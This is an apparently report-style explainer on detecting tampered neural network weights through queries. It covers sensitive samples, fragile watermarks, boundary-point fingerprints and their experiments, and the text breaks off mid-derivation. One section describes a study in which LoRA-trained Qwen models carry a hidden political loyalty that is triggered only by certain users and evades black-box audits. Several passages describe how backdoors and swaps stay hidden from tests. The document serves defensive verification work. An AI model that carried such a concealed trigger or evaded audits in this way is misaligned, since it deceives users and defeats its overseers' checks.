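# Sensitive-sample and fragile fingerprinting: checking whether a neural network's weights have been changed

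## Checking a model that can be queried but not inspected

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting and fragile watermarking are ways to check, through queries alone, whether anyone has changed a neural network's weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the network uses to compute its answers. Anyone who can edit the file that stores them can change what the model does. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) proposed sensitive samples for image classifiers in *VerIDeep*, and *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces the field back to their work. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, which many customers reach only through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text.

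The Chinese company Moonshot AI had this problem with its Kimi language models. It publishes their weights, and other companies run the models on their own servers and sell access. After one release, users began to report odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post that accompanied the K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong decoding settings, which control how software picks words from the model's output. Other discrepancies were subtler. One evaluation showed a stark gap between a third party's API and Moonshot's own, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

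Moonshot had the approved weights on its own disks but could not see what the other companies had loaded. It responded with six benchmarks that take about 15 hours to run in sequence on two eight-GPU servers. The benchmarks measure whether a host's answers are good enough, not whether the host is running the same weights. A bad setting and a changed model can look much alike from outside. The post does not accuse anyone of swapping the model, though one benchmark is there partly to catch quantisation, a form of compression that changes the weights.

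### Owner, host, user, checker

In the setting that He and colleagues describe, an owner uploads a model $f_\theta$ to a host, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. The host answers queries with a model $f_{\theta'}$. The owner wants to know whether $\theta'$ equals $\theta$, but can only send inputs $x$ and look at the answers $f_{\theta'}(x)$. The reference model $f_\theta$ is the version the owner approved, and $f_{\theta'}$ is the served model. Any unapproved difference between their weights counts as tampering, whatever the motive.

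Users, who send the everyday queries, may want the assurance more than the owner does. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a method for language models, therefore adds a trusted third party that stores the test inputs and gives them to anyone who wants to run a check. The method keeps the inputs from the host, which could otherwise prepare for them. If the weights are public, a user can also download the reference model and take the owner's role. For this reason, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the user and the auditor as one person.

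According to He et al., the change could have come from an attacker who intercepts the upload, an attacker who breaks into the host's storage, or a host that wants to save money. Cai et al. add a more innocent case, in which a busy host sends requests to a less loaded variant of the model without telling anyone.

The tamperer may also work for the organisation that trained and runs the model. The owner and host are then the same company, and the relevant division is between the people who approved the model and those who can change its weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point to engineers with hands-on access to training pipelines and weights, and to executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. One attack that concerns them is a model swap, in which someone separately trains a poisoned copy and replaces the legitimate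 weights with it. Comparing the deployed model with the reference model could expose a swap, but not an insider who poisoned the training data before the model was approved, because the reference model would have the same flaw.

### What the checker can see

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that add up to one:

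$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An image classifier assigns probabilities to classes such as "stop sign", with the temperature $T$ set to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the top-1 label. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The host's software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A low $T$ concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high $T$ spreads it out. When $T$ is clearly above zero, the pick is partly random, so an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same prompt, whereas an unchanged classifier normally returns the same label for the same image.

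How much of this reaches the checker depends on the level of access:

- White-box access means that the checker can read the weights.
- Grey-box access means that the checker sees output probabilities, or some of them, along with each answer.
- Black-box access means that the checker sees only the final label or text.

Papers differ in what they call "black-box". He et al. use the term even where the service returns probabilities, while *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) calls access to logits "grey-box", as this report does.

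How much a checker can detect depends on its level of access. Suppose tampering raises one logit by 0.3. On an input where the two leading logits are 9 and 2, with the rest negligible, raising the lower one reduces the top probability from 0.9991 to 0.9988. A grey-box checker can notice this if the service reports enough digits, but a black-box checker sees the same label as before. On an input where the two logits are 3.0 and 2.8, the same rise lowers the first class's probability from 0.55 to 0.475, so the label changes to the second class.

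Cai and colleagues tabulated the token probabilities that eleven providers offered in March 2025. Four of them (AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic) returned none, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 at each position, and the rest returned between one and five. Providers can also withdraw access. Several large ones removed or restricted the parameter that lets users bias logits after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct the full logits. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing language-model APIs, assumes that the auditor receives only text, which is the safer assumption when planning an audit.

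The level of access can change during a check. Both He et al. and Bai et al. assume white-box access to the reference model while the owner prepares the test inputs. The checker has to work from answers only later, when someone sends those inputs to the served model.

### What tampering does to the weights

The experiments in this field mostly draw on five kinds of tampering.

| Kind | What the tamperer does | What happens to the weights |
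|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data | Any weight can move, usually by a little |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on | Each chosen weight matrix gains the product of two thin matrices |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Trains the model to misbehave when a chosen pattern appears | A few selected weights move in some attacks, all of them in others |
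| Quantisation | Stores the weights in fewer bits, to save memory and computation | Each weight moves to the nearest value on a coarser grid |
| Replacement | Runs another model under the approved name | The new weights need bear no relation to the old ones |

A LoRA update can change every weight in a matrix, even though it is low-rank and has few trainable numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 update has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under one per cent of the 16.8 million in the matrix. Those numbers form two smaller matrices, which are multiplied to produce a full-sized matrix that is added to the original weights. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes but not how many weights they can affect.

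Unlike the other rows in the table, a backdoor is a goal, which the tamperer can achieve in several ways. He et al. mention retraining a few critical neurons, fine-tuning on poisoned data, and training a new model on a poisoned dataset.

Hosts quantise or replace models mostly to save money, and the customer may never notice. He and colleagues cite a case in which quantisation and pruning (setting unimportant weights to zero) together shrank the image classifier VGG-16 by a factor of 49 and reduced its accuracy by 0.33%. For language models, *AgentProv* (2026) lists a quantised variant, a cheaper substitute trained on the advertised model's outputs, and a wrapper that forwards requests to an openly available model. A host can also make the substitution on only a fraction of requests, so any single answer may come from the right weights.

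### Why a reported hash is not enough

The standard way to check whether an ordinary file has changed is to compare cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file that yields the same one. A checker who can read the weights that are actually answering queries can compute their hash and compare it with the reference model's. This one comparison covers every weight, and the checker doesn't need to know what the tamperer wanted. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this defence against model swaps, with developers signing each saved copy of the weights and verifying it at every stage. If anything, the test is too strict, because editing a comment in a file changes its hash but, as Gao and colleagues remark, should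 not count as a change to the model.

A checker who can only query a model through an API cannot access the weights and must trust the hash the host reports. A dishonest host can keep an unmodified copy of the reference model, hash that copy on request, and serve a different model. Asking for the file does not help either because, as He and colleagues point out, the host can return the original while a different model answers the queries. A correct hash shows that the host has the right file, but not that the host uses it to answer queries. Proving that requires an additional mechanism, such as hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs of inference.

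If the host is honest and an outsider has altered the stored model, the hash the host reports will reveal the change. This check fails if the tamperer controls the software that reports the hash. A dishonest host does control it, and an insider with administrator rights may. The user can then check the model only by examining its answers to queries.

### Why ordinary test inputs miss a backdoor

Comparing the served model's answers with the reference model's on a few hundred ordinary inputs catches crude damage but misses a backdoor, because the attacker has built the backdoor to pass this test. In the notation of He and colleagues, the attacker wants $f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every normal input $x$, and a wrong answer on $x + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a trigger that the attacker has picked. In their example, the model recognises faces and the trigger is a particular pair of glasses.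 The model names people correctly until they put on the glasses, when it identifies them as "A. J. Buckley". An attacker could use this to get through a door that opens for Buckley. The checker does not know about the glasses, and testing more photographs of faces without them would not reveal the trigger.

Changes are even easier to hide in language models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used LoRA to train three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already showed extreme views that would serve that politician. A training penalty kept the models close to the original on everyday conversations. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. On everyday ones, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original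 next-token probabilities stayed below 0.006 nats, where zero means they are identical. Five fixed prompting techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician to ask about.

Those auditors had a harder task than checking for tampering. They were looking for the bad behaviour, so they had to find inputs close to the condition that triggers it. Someone who holds the reference model can simply check whether the weights have changed, and any input on which the two models visibly disagree will show that they have, even if it has nothing to do with politicians or glasses. A divergence of a few thousandths also means that the models do differ on everyday prompts, though too slightly to see in a handful of answers.

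### Two ways to make a change visible

One way is to look for inputs on which a small change of weights has a large effect. The invented example above contained one: an input with logits of 3.0 and 2.8 gives away a shift that an input with logits of 9 and 2 conceals. An owner with white-box access to the reference model need not wait to stumble on such inputs and can compute them. An input that the owner has optimised in this way is a sensitive sample. A set of them, stored together with the reference model's answers, is a fragile fingerprint. The check consists of sending the samples to the served model and comparing the answers, and the reference model stays exactly as it was. (Other researchers build fingerprints with the opposite property, meant to survive fine-tuning so that an owner can prove where a stolen model came from.)

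The other approach is a fragile watermark, a mark that the owner embeds in the model's weights or behaviour so that later modification destroys it. Gao and colleagues use "fragile watermark" for both approaches, so a paper's title is not a reliable guide to which one it means. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, object that embedding a mark is invasive and often reduces the model's performance somewhat. They design fingerprints themselves, so they are hardly neutral, but embedding is invasive for any mark that the owner has to train or write into the weights. The owner also has to add a watermark before evaluating the model, whereas they can compute a fingerprint afterwards, because the marked model is the one that people will use and therefore the one that needs approval.

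## Sensitive samples: inputs chosen to react to weight changes

An owner computing a sensitive sample has the whole reference model but does not know how someone might tamper with it. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He et al., 2019) starts with a definition that depends on knowing how the weights were changed, then removes that dependence. He et al. had already described the method in 2018, and the 2019 conference version has further experiments.

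Let $W$ be the weights under consideration, $\Delta w$ the change that someone makes to them, and $f(W,x)$ the list of $r$ class probabilities that the model gives for an input $x$. The best test input $v$ is the one on which the changed and unchanged models differ most:

$$v = \arg\max_x \; \lVert f(W+\Delta w, x) - f(W,x) \rVert_2^2$$

### Removing the unknown change

If the change is small, calculus gives a good estimate of its effect. The gradient $\nabla_W f_i$ lists how fast the $i$-th probability rises as each weight rises. Multiplying each entry by the change in that weight and adding up the results gives the first-order Taylor approximation:

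$$f_i(W+\Delta w, x) - f_i(W,x) \approx \nabla_W f_i(W,x)^{\top} \Delta w$$

The error shrinks with the square of the change, so the estimate suits light fine-tuning better than wholesale replacement.

The unknown $\Delta w$ is still there. He and colleagues get rid of it by treating the square of the right-hand side as proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Adding up over all the outputs then gives the quantity that they call sensitivity:

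$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert \nabla_W f_i(W,x) \rVert_2^2 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\partial f/\partial W$ is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of its squared entries. The owner can compute $S(x)$ from the reference model alone.

The replacement of the product by the gradient's length needs a closer look, because it isn't true for every change. Write $g$ for one of the gradients and $\varphi$ for the angle between $g$ and $\Delta w$. Then

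$$(g^{\top}\Delta w)^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 \, \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2 \cos^2\varphi$$

The angle differs from input to input, so the output can change little even when the gradient is long. The step holds on average if $\Delta w$ has a fixed length and is equally likely to point in any direction. The mean of $\cos^2\varphi$ is then $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of weights, and the expected squared difference in the outputs is $\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2 S(x)/s$. The input with the largest $S$ is therefore the best choice.

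The derivation by He and colleagues supports the claim that a sensitive sample reacts strongly to the average small weight change. This is weaker than their claim that customers can detect arbitrary changes to their models, because real tampering rarely changes the weights in a random direction. Fine-tuning follows the slope of a training loss, and an attacker can choose the direction of the change.

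### A two-weight example

A classifier with two weights, $w = (2,-1)$, shows the difference. It gives one of two classes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)\,x$, so $S(x) = p^2(1-p)^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$.

| Input | $S$ | $p$ before | $p$ after change (0.1, 0.1) | $p$ after change (0.2, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.011 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
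| (1, 2) | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.500 |

By this measure, (1, 2) is about 28 times as sensitive as (1, 0). Its probability also moves more under the change (0.1, 0.1), by 0.074 against 0.010. But under the change (0.2, −0.1), its probability stays the same, because the increase in the first weight adds 0.2 to the logit and the decrease in the second, which the input multiplies by 2, subtracts 0.2. The probability for (1, 0) moves from 0.881 to 0.900, which a grey-box checker could notice. A black-box checker would see the same label as before on both inputs and would not detect the change.

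The change (0.2, −0.1) lies along a blind direction of the input (1, 2), meaning a direction of weight change that, to first order, leaves the output on that input unchanged. In this classifier the logit is a plain weighted sum, so the output stays the same however far the weights move in that direction. In a deep network, a large enough step along a blind direction can still change the output.

This change multiplies both weights by 1.1. Scaling both weights by the same factor leaves a logit of zero at zero, so a fingerprint made only of inputs with $p = 0.5$ would miss the change, no matter how many inputs it had. Adding the input (1, 0) fixes this, because any change to the two weights changes the output for at least one of the two inputs.

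A few inputs cannot detect every possible change to a network with a realistic number of weights. The $r$ probabilities add up to one, so a single input can respond to at most $r-1$ independent directions. A last layer that receives signals from 4,096 neurons, the units that make up each layer, has $4{,}096\,r$ weights, so ten inputs respond to less than 0.25% of the independent directions. A small fingerprint can still work because a random change almost never falls entirely within the remaining directions, but the owner can't rule out a change that does.

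### Climbing towards a sensitive input

The owner finds a high value of $S$ by projected gradient ascent. The search starts with an ordinary image $v_0$, computes how $S$ would change with each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. Any pixel value that has left the valid range of 0 to 255 goes back to the nearest end of the range, which is the "projection". The search then repeats these steps, subject to two constraints:

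$$\max_x \; S(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad x \in [0,255]^m \;\text{ and }\; \lVert x - v_0 \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $m$ is the number of pixels and $\epsilon$ limits how far the image may drift from the original. He and colleagues stopped after at most 1,000 steps, and a sample took 3.2 seconds on average on a server with one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

The limit on drift is meant to keep test images looking like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest host has a harder time picking them out and answering them with the reference model. The limit also reduces sensitivity. When He and colleagues removed it for a face-recognition model, sensitivity rose until it levelled off at a high value, but visible artefacts appeared in the face image.

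The technique resembles the making of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model with fixed weights gets them wrong. The owner instead alters a sensitive sample so that the model's answer will change if the weights do. The reference model need not get the sample wrong.

In their experiments, He and colleagues took $W$ to be only the weights of the last layer. They argue that every attack they knew of has to modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. The restriction also makes it possible to see what the search rewards. Let $h(x)$ be the signals that reach the last layer, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Working out the derivative of the softmax gives

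$$S(x) = \lVert h(x) \rVert_2^2 \; \sum_{i,j} p_i^2 (\delta_{ij} - p_j)^2$$

The sum is zero when one class has all the probability. It is 0.25 when two classes tie at 0.5 each, and about 0.22 for a three-way tie. So the search favours images that drive strong signals into the last layer and leave the model undecided between classes. The indecision is also why the method works for a checker who sees only labels, since a near-tie is easily tipped. (Other researchers have since aimed at such near-ties directly.)

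For a face-recognition model with a single layer, the samples came out brighter than the original photographs. He and colleagues attribute this to the many pixels that the projection cut off at 255. The brightening also fits the formula, because the pixels in a one-layer model are themselves the signals $h(x)$, so brighter pixels raise $S$ and the search keeps brightening them.

An undecided input still helps if someone edits only the earlier layers, because any shift in the logits changes the probabilities through the same softmax. But the search isn't designed to make the logits more sensitive to those earlier weights, so the derivation doesn't show how well the samples would detect such edits.

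### Inactive neurons and the choice of a set

Some blind directions are easy to find. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, the weights leading out of it multiply zero, so changing them doesn't affect the network's answer for that image. Likewise, a zero entry in $h(x)$ contributes nothing to $S$ in the formula above.

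He and colleagues therefore choose samples that together activate as many neurons as possible, a procedure they call Maximum Active-Neuron Cover. The owner generates a large pool of sensitive samples, 100 in the 2018 experiments and 500 in the 2019 ones, and records which neurons each sample activates. The owner first picks the sample that activates the most neurons for the fingerprint, then repeatedly adds whichever sample activates the most neurons not yet covered. This greedy rule may miss the best set, but finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

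For the face-recognition model VGG-Face, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Changing only the weights leading out of the other 800 neurons would not have changed any of the ten answers.

Covering a neuron doesn't remove every blind direction that involves it. In the two-weight example, the input (1, 2) has two non-zero entries, so it counts as covering everything, and adding (1, 0) gains nothing under the greedy rule. But (1, 0) detects the change (0.2, −0.1), which (1, 2) misses. A rule that preferred samples whose gradients point in different directions would have kept (1, 0).

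### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, the checker had only the top-1 label for each sample, and He and colleagues counted tampering as detected if at least one label in the set changed.

The largest model was VGG-Face, with 16 layers. The attacker retrained selected neurons to insert a trojan (a backdoor activated by a trigger), and the trigger worked every time. One sensitive sample detected the change in 94.1% of trials, two in 99.8%, and three in all 10,000 trials.

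The second model was a seven-layer network that recognises more than 40 kinds of German traffic sign. The attacker fine-tuned it on poisoned data so that it would misread stop signs. In the error-generic version, the attacker accepted any wrong answer, and two sensitive samples detected the change in 99.97% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. Two sensitive samples drawn from the bag at random, rather than selected for the neurons they activated, detected it in 92.9%, so most of the gain over ordinary images came from the search for sensitive samples and a smaller part from the selection. In the error-specific version, the attacker wanted the model to read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a single sensitive sample detected the change in 97.9% of trials.

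Compression was harder to detect. He et al. cut the weights of a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 32 bits to 8, which lowered its accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points. One sample detected the change in only 50.3% of trials, while five detected it in 99.1% and ten in 99.96%. Compression is probably harder to detect because rounding moves each weight only a little, some up and some down, so much of the effect on any one logit cancels out.

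In the conference version, He and colleagues retrained the compressed model to recover most of the lost accuracy, reaching 86.94% against 87.59% for the original. The change went undetected in 48.9% of trials with one sample and in 0.04% with eight. The compressed model was therefore no harder to detect, even though its accuracy was close to the original's.

The test closest to the random change in the derivation used a single-layer network that recognises 40 faces. He and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one to a randomly chosen fraction of its weights. With noise on 1% of the weights, the detection rate was above 95%. Trained weights are usually much smaller than one, so this test involved large changes to a small fraction of the weights and provides little evidence about detecting small changes to every weight.

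They also tried three ways to make test images for VGG-Face that take less computation than the search: adding random noise to a photograph, rotating it, or distorting it. All three worked better than untouched photographs but not as well as the search.

Ordinary images can also detect weight changes if the checker uses enough of them. He and colleagues needed 28 ordinary photographs or 2 selected sensitive samples to reduce the chance of missing the VGG-Face trojan to one in a thousand. For the compressed model, they needed 189 or 18. The gap was widest for the error-specific attack, where a miss rate of one in a hundred million took 309 ordinary images or 3 selected samples.

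Only one set of 28 ordinary photographs in a thousand would miss the change. If each photograph is an independent try, the trojan altered the label on roughly one photograph in five, so it was noticeable on normal inputs. A more careful attacker, for instance one who trained the altered model to match the original's outputs, would give sensitive samples a harder test than any of these.

The very small miss rates should also be read cautiously. He and colleagues repeated the comparison a hundred million times, which is feasible with fresh draws of test images but not with freshly attacked models. The rates therefore measure how often a set of samples fails against the particular models the researchers attacked, not how often the method would fail across a hundred million different attackers.

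### What richer answers add

The next table gives the detection rates, in per cent, that He and colleagues report for a single sensitive sample when the service returns more than one label.

| Attack | Top label | Top 3 labels | All probabilities, 1 decimal | All probabilities, 2 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face trojan | 94.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, error-generic | 87.7 | 100 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
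| Traffic signs, error-specific | 97.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit compression | 50.3 | 100 | 54.1 | 71.2 |

An ordered list of the top three labels detects weight changes surprisingly well compared with a full list of rounded probabilities. He and colleagues explain that most of the probabilities are so small that they round to zero, which discards the information in them. The ordered list keeps some of that information because it changes whenever two neighbours among the top four classes swap places, however small their probabilities are. Probabilities given to many decimals would reveal more than either, but probabilities rounded to a single decimal may reveal less than a short ranked list.

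With three samples on the compressed model, comparing only the top label detected 95.2% of cases, while comparing the top class's probability to two decimals detected 87.9%. The second comparison must have left out the label, because checking the probability as well as the label can't lower the detection rate. A checker who receives both the label and the probability should therefore compare both.

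### An attacker who makes sensitive samples too

He and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method, generates sensitive samples from the original model, and fine-tunes the tampered model on them, hoping the owner's samples will stop reacting. In the traffic-sign experiments, this made the tampering easier to detect. With one sample, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the error-generic attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the error-specific one. According to them, the extra training moves the weights further from the original, and samples the attacker has not seen react to that added change.

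The result depends on the attacker's samples and the owner's coming from different starting images, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who obtains the owner's samples.

### Limits of the original method

The networks in these experiments had one to sixteen layers and sorted images into a fixed list of classes, so the numbers don't transfer to a language model with billions of weights. He and colleagues also assume that the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Under that assumption, an unchanged model never triggers an alarm, and they describe zero false positives as guaranteed.

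A mismatch shows that the model has changed, but not whether the change was malicious. An approved update also causes a mismatch, so the owner has to make a new fingerprint after every update. This didn't take long for these models. At 3.2 seconds per sample, a bag of 500 takes about 27 minutes.

In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) dispute the guarantee of no false alarms. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the rounding depends on the compiler, the hardware and other platform details. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on the owner's machine and the host's. Docena and colleagues raise an alarm only when a probability moves by at least one percentage point. To check this threshold, they ran their samples through the same weights stored in 16 bits and in 32 bits, and the outputs differed by at most 0.004 percentage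 points.

They treat a difference between 16 and 32 bits as innocent, while He and colleagues treat a cut from 32 bits to 8 as an attack, though both change the stored weights. By setting a threshold, an owner decides which changes to allow, and an owner who has approved only the 32-bit version may not want to allow the 16-bit one.

### Two other ways to search

Docena and colleagues replace the hill climb with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. The owner expresses the network, a typical trojan and the required change in the output as constraints, and the solver looks for an image that satisfies them. The solver needs no good starting point, and the owner can add conditions that a hill climb handles badly. The solver is slow, though, because each ReLU neuron can be either on or off, and even the smallest network, with 60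 of them, has $2^{60}$ combinations. They therefore try the on-off patterns that are most common in the training data first. On tiny networks that distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs in 14-by-14-pixel images, this found samples for models with up to about 15,000 weights, but the solver ran out of resources at about 25,000. A sample found for one typical trojan may miss another, and Docena and colleagues accept that passing the test can't fully guarantee the model's integrity.

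A hill climb can also stop at a minor peak, since $S$ may have many. In *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues search more widely in a smaller space. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Bayesian optimisation then searches over these lists. It estimates statistically how good each untried point might be, tests a promising one, and updates the estimate. Their released code compares the method with random training images and with the hill climb of He and colleagues. The group published a journal article on the same problem, *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization*, in 2022. A wider search can find a more sensitive image, but even the best single image responds to at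 most $r-1$ independent directions of change, so the owner still needs several images.

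## Inputs near a decision boundary, for services that return only a label

If a service returns only the top-1 label, a weight change is visible only when it changes which class ranks first. Sensitive samples partly address this, because the gradient search tends to end at inputs where no class has a clear lead. But an input can have a large gradient and still be far from changing its label. In the last-layer formula, sensitivity is the squared strength of the signals, $\lVert h \rVert^2$, multiplied by a term that is larger when no class has a clear lead, so strong signals can make sensitivity high even when one class is clearly ahead.

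Suppose a two-class model receives two inputs. The first has $\lVert h \rVert^2 = 100$ and a top probability of 0.9, which gives a sensitivity of 3.24. The second has $\lVert h \rVert^2 = 10$ and a top probability of 0.501, which gives 2.5. The gradient search ranks the first input higher, but a black-box checker should use the second, because a small drop in its top probability changes its label. The first input's top probability would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.5.

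A decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score. Tampering shifts the boundary, and an input's label changes when the boundary moves across that input. Several groups have therefore searched directly for inputs close to a boundary.

### The smallest weight change that flips a label

Let $a$ be the top class for an input $x$ and $b$ the runner-up. The margin is the difference between their logits, $m(W,x) = z_a(W,x) - z_b(W,x)$, and it stays positive as long as $a$ leads. The first-order approximation from the previous section gives

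$$m(W+\Delta w, x) \approx m(W,x) + \nabla_W m(W,x)^{\top} \Delta w$$

The label flips when the right-hand side drops below zero. Among all changes of the same length, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the margin most, by $\lVert \nabla_W m \rVert \, \lVert \Delta w \rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the label therefore has a length of about

$$\lVert \Delta w \rVert_{\min} \approx \frac{m(W,x)}{\lVert \nabla_W m(W,x) \rVert}$$

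This length is the input's flip distance. If there are more than two classes, the owner can compute it for each rival and take the smallest value, since the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach. Some invented numbers:

| Input | Margin | Norm of the margin's gradient | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 4 | 0.005 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

Input C has the largest gradient, but its label is 100 times harder to flip than A's. If only last-layer weights can change, the two inputs at the start of this section have flip distances of 0.155 and 0.0009. Ranking them by flip distance therefore reverses the order from the gradient search.

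The flip distance applies to a weight change in the most effective direction, and most changes of the same length move the margin much less. In a model with a million weights, a random change typically moves the margin a thousandth as far as the most effective change of the same length. A random change would need a length of about 5, or about 0.005 per weight, to move input A's margin by 0.02. An input close to the boundary also still has blind directions.

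A single input near a two-class boundary will miss about half of all random weight changes, because they move the boundary away from the input and leave its label the same. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) uses pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary, so that a shift in either direction should change the label of one of them.

### Making the inputs without seeing the weights

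An early method of this kind was *AID* (2021), by Aramoon, Chen and Qu, who called their test inputs edge-points. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) says that AID finds edge-points by reducing the variance between the class logits, so that no class scores much higher than the others. Aramoon, Chen and Qu report that at most four edge-points were enough to detect eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, from top-1 labels alone.

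Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed *PublicCheck* so that anyone who pays for a service could check it, including a broker who resells a model without seeing its weights. A trusted server holds the reference model and gives each customer a few fresh inputs with the expected labels. Customers use each input only once, because a host that has recognised an input could answer it correctly the next time.

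The inputs also have to look like ordinary traffic, so Wang and colleagues alter an image's content rather than its individual pixels. Their search, like the Bayesian search described earlier, works on an autoencoder's compressed version of an image. It adds noise to this version until the rebuilt image gets a different label, then draws fresh noise at about that level. The resulting images lie close to the boundary, on both sides. A filter then removes any that look too unlike real images of their class. The search needs only the reference model's outputs, but someone must first train the autoencoder on data similar to the model's training data.

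To test whether a host could pick these inputs out, Wang and colleagues built a detector that flags images an autoencoder reconstructs badly. It flagged more than 91.2% of images with pixel-level changes but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. People may still notice PublicCheck's changes. In ImageNet photographs, Bai and colleagues found these changes, such as a wolf's distorted eye, considerably more noticeable than faint changes to pixels. Wang and colleagues had expected lower image quality on collections with mixed subjects, which are harder for an autoencoder to rebuild than faces alone.

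Their experiments also measured how closeness to the boundary affects detection. The images stay closer to the boundary when the search adds less noise around the boundary level. The table gives average detection rates in per cent.

| Noise scale | 1 input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | Inputs needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 59.0 | 94.9 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 95.5 | 7 |
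| 0.50 | 30.3 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 9 |

At a noise scale of 0.50, two inputs do about as well as two independent tries, which would detect 51% of changes. At 0.05, they detect 94.9%, compared with 83% for two independent tries, possibly because the closer images sit on both sides of the boundary and so work like the pairs described above.

Wang and colleagues compared PublicCheck with sensitive samples on a CIFAR-10 classifier after pruning about 20% of its weights and retraining the rest. Two PublicCheck inputs detected the change in 98% of trials, two sensitive samples in about 84.4%, and two ordinary images in under 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning removes weights with low activation, and that gradient-based samples are least sensitive to those weights. The two methods performed about equally well against backdoors.

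They also say that PublicCheck takes about 1 second to make an input for a face classifier, compared with roughly 369 seconds for a sensitive sample. This comparison somewhat overstates PublicCheck's advantage. The 1-second figure is for the widest noise, which requires nine inputs to reach a 100% detection rate. At the default setting, an input takes about 9 seconds. The 369 seconds include making ten candidates for each sensitive sample kept. One candidate takes about 30 seconds, so PublicCheck is still faster, not counting the time to train the autoencoder.

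Bai and colleagues doubt that anyone needs to make fingerprints without the weights, because the owner has the weights and can pass finished inputs to a trusted third party. They also warn that someone who builds a fingerprint by querying a model can't be sure the model is still intact. If it isn't, later checks will accept the tampered version as the original. This objection is serious when a customer takes the live service as the reference. It is weaker against the scheme in *PublicCheck*, where the developer supplies the reference model to the trusted server, but customers then have to trust that transfer.

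### Points where more classes meet

At a two-class boundary, an input has only one likely alternative to its current label. Bai and colleagues look for points where $K$ classes tie, and call their method intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting, or IBSF. The owner starts from a normal image, takes the $K$ classes that the reference model considers most probable, and adjusts the pixels in small steps to maximise

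$$H(x) = -\sum_{i \in C} p_i \log p_i$$

where $C$ is the set of those $K$ classes. This is the part of the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that comes from the chosen classes. As with sensitive samples, the search limits how far the image may drift. Making the inputs requires white-box access to the reference model, while the check needs only top-1 labels.

Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that a larger $K$ makes an input more sensitive. They measure the effect of tampering by the cross-entropy between the old probabilities $p_i$ and the new ones $p_i + \Delta p_i$, and assume that tampering is equally likely to shift the boundary in any direction, so that the average $\Delta p_i$ is zero. The expected effect is then

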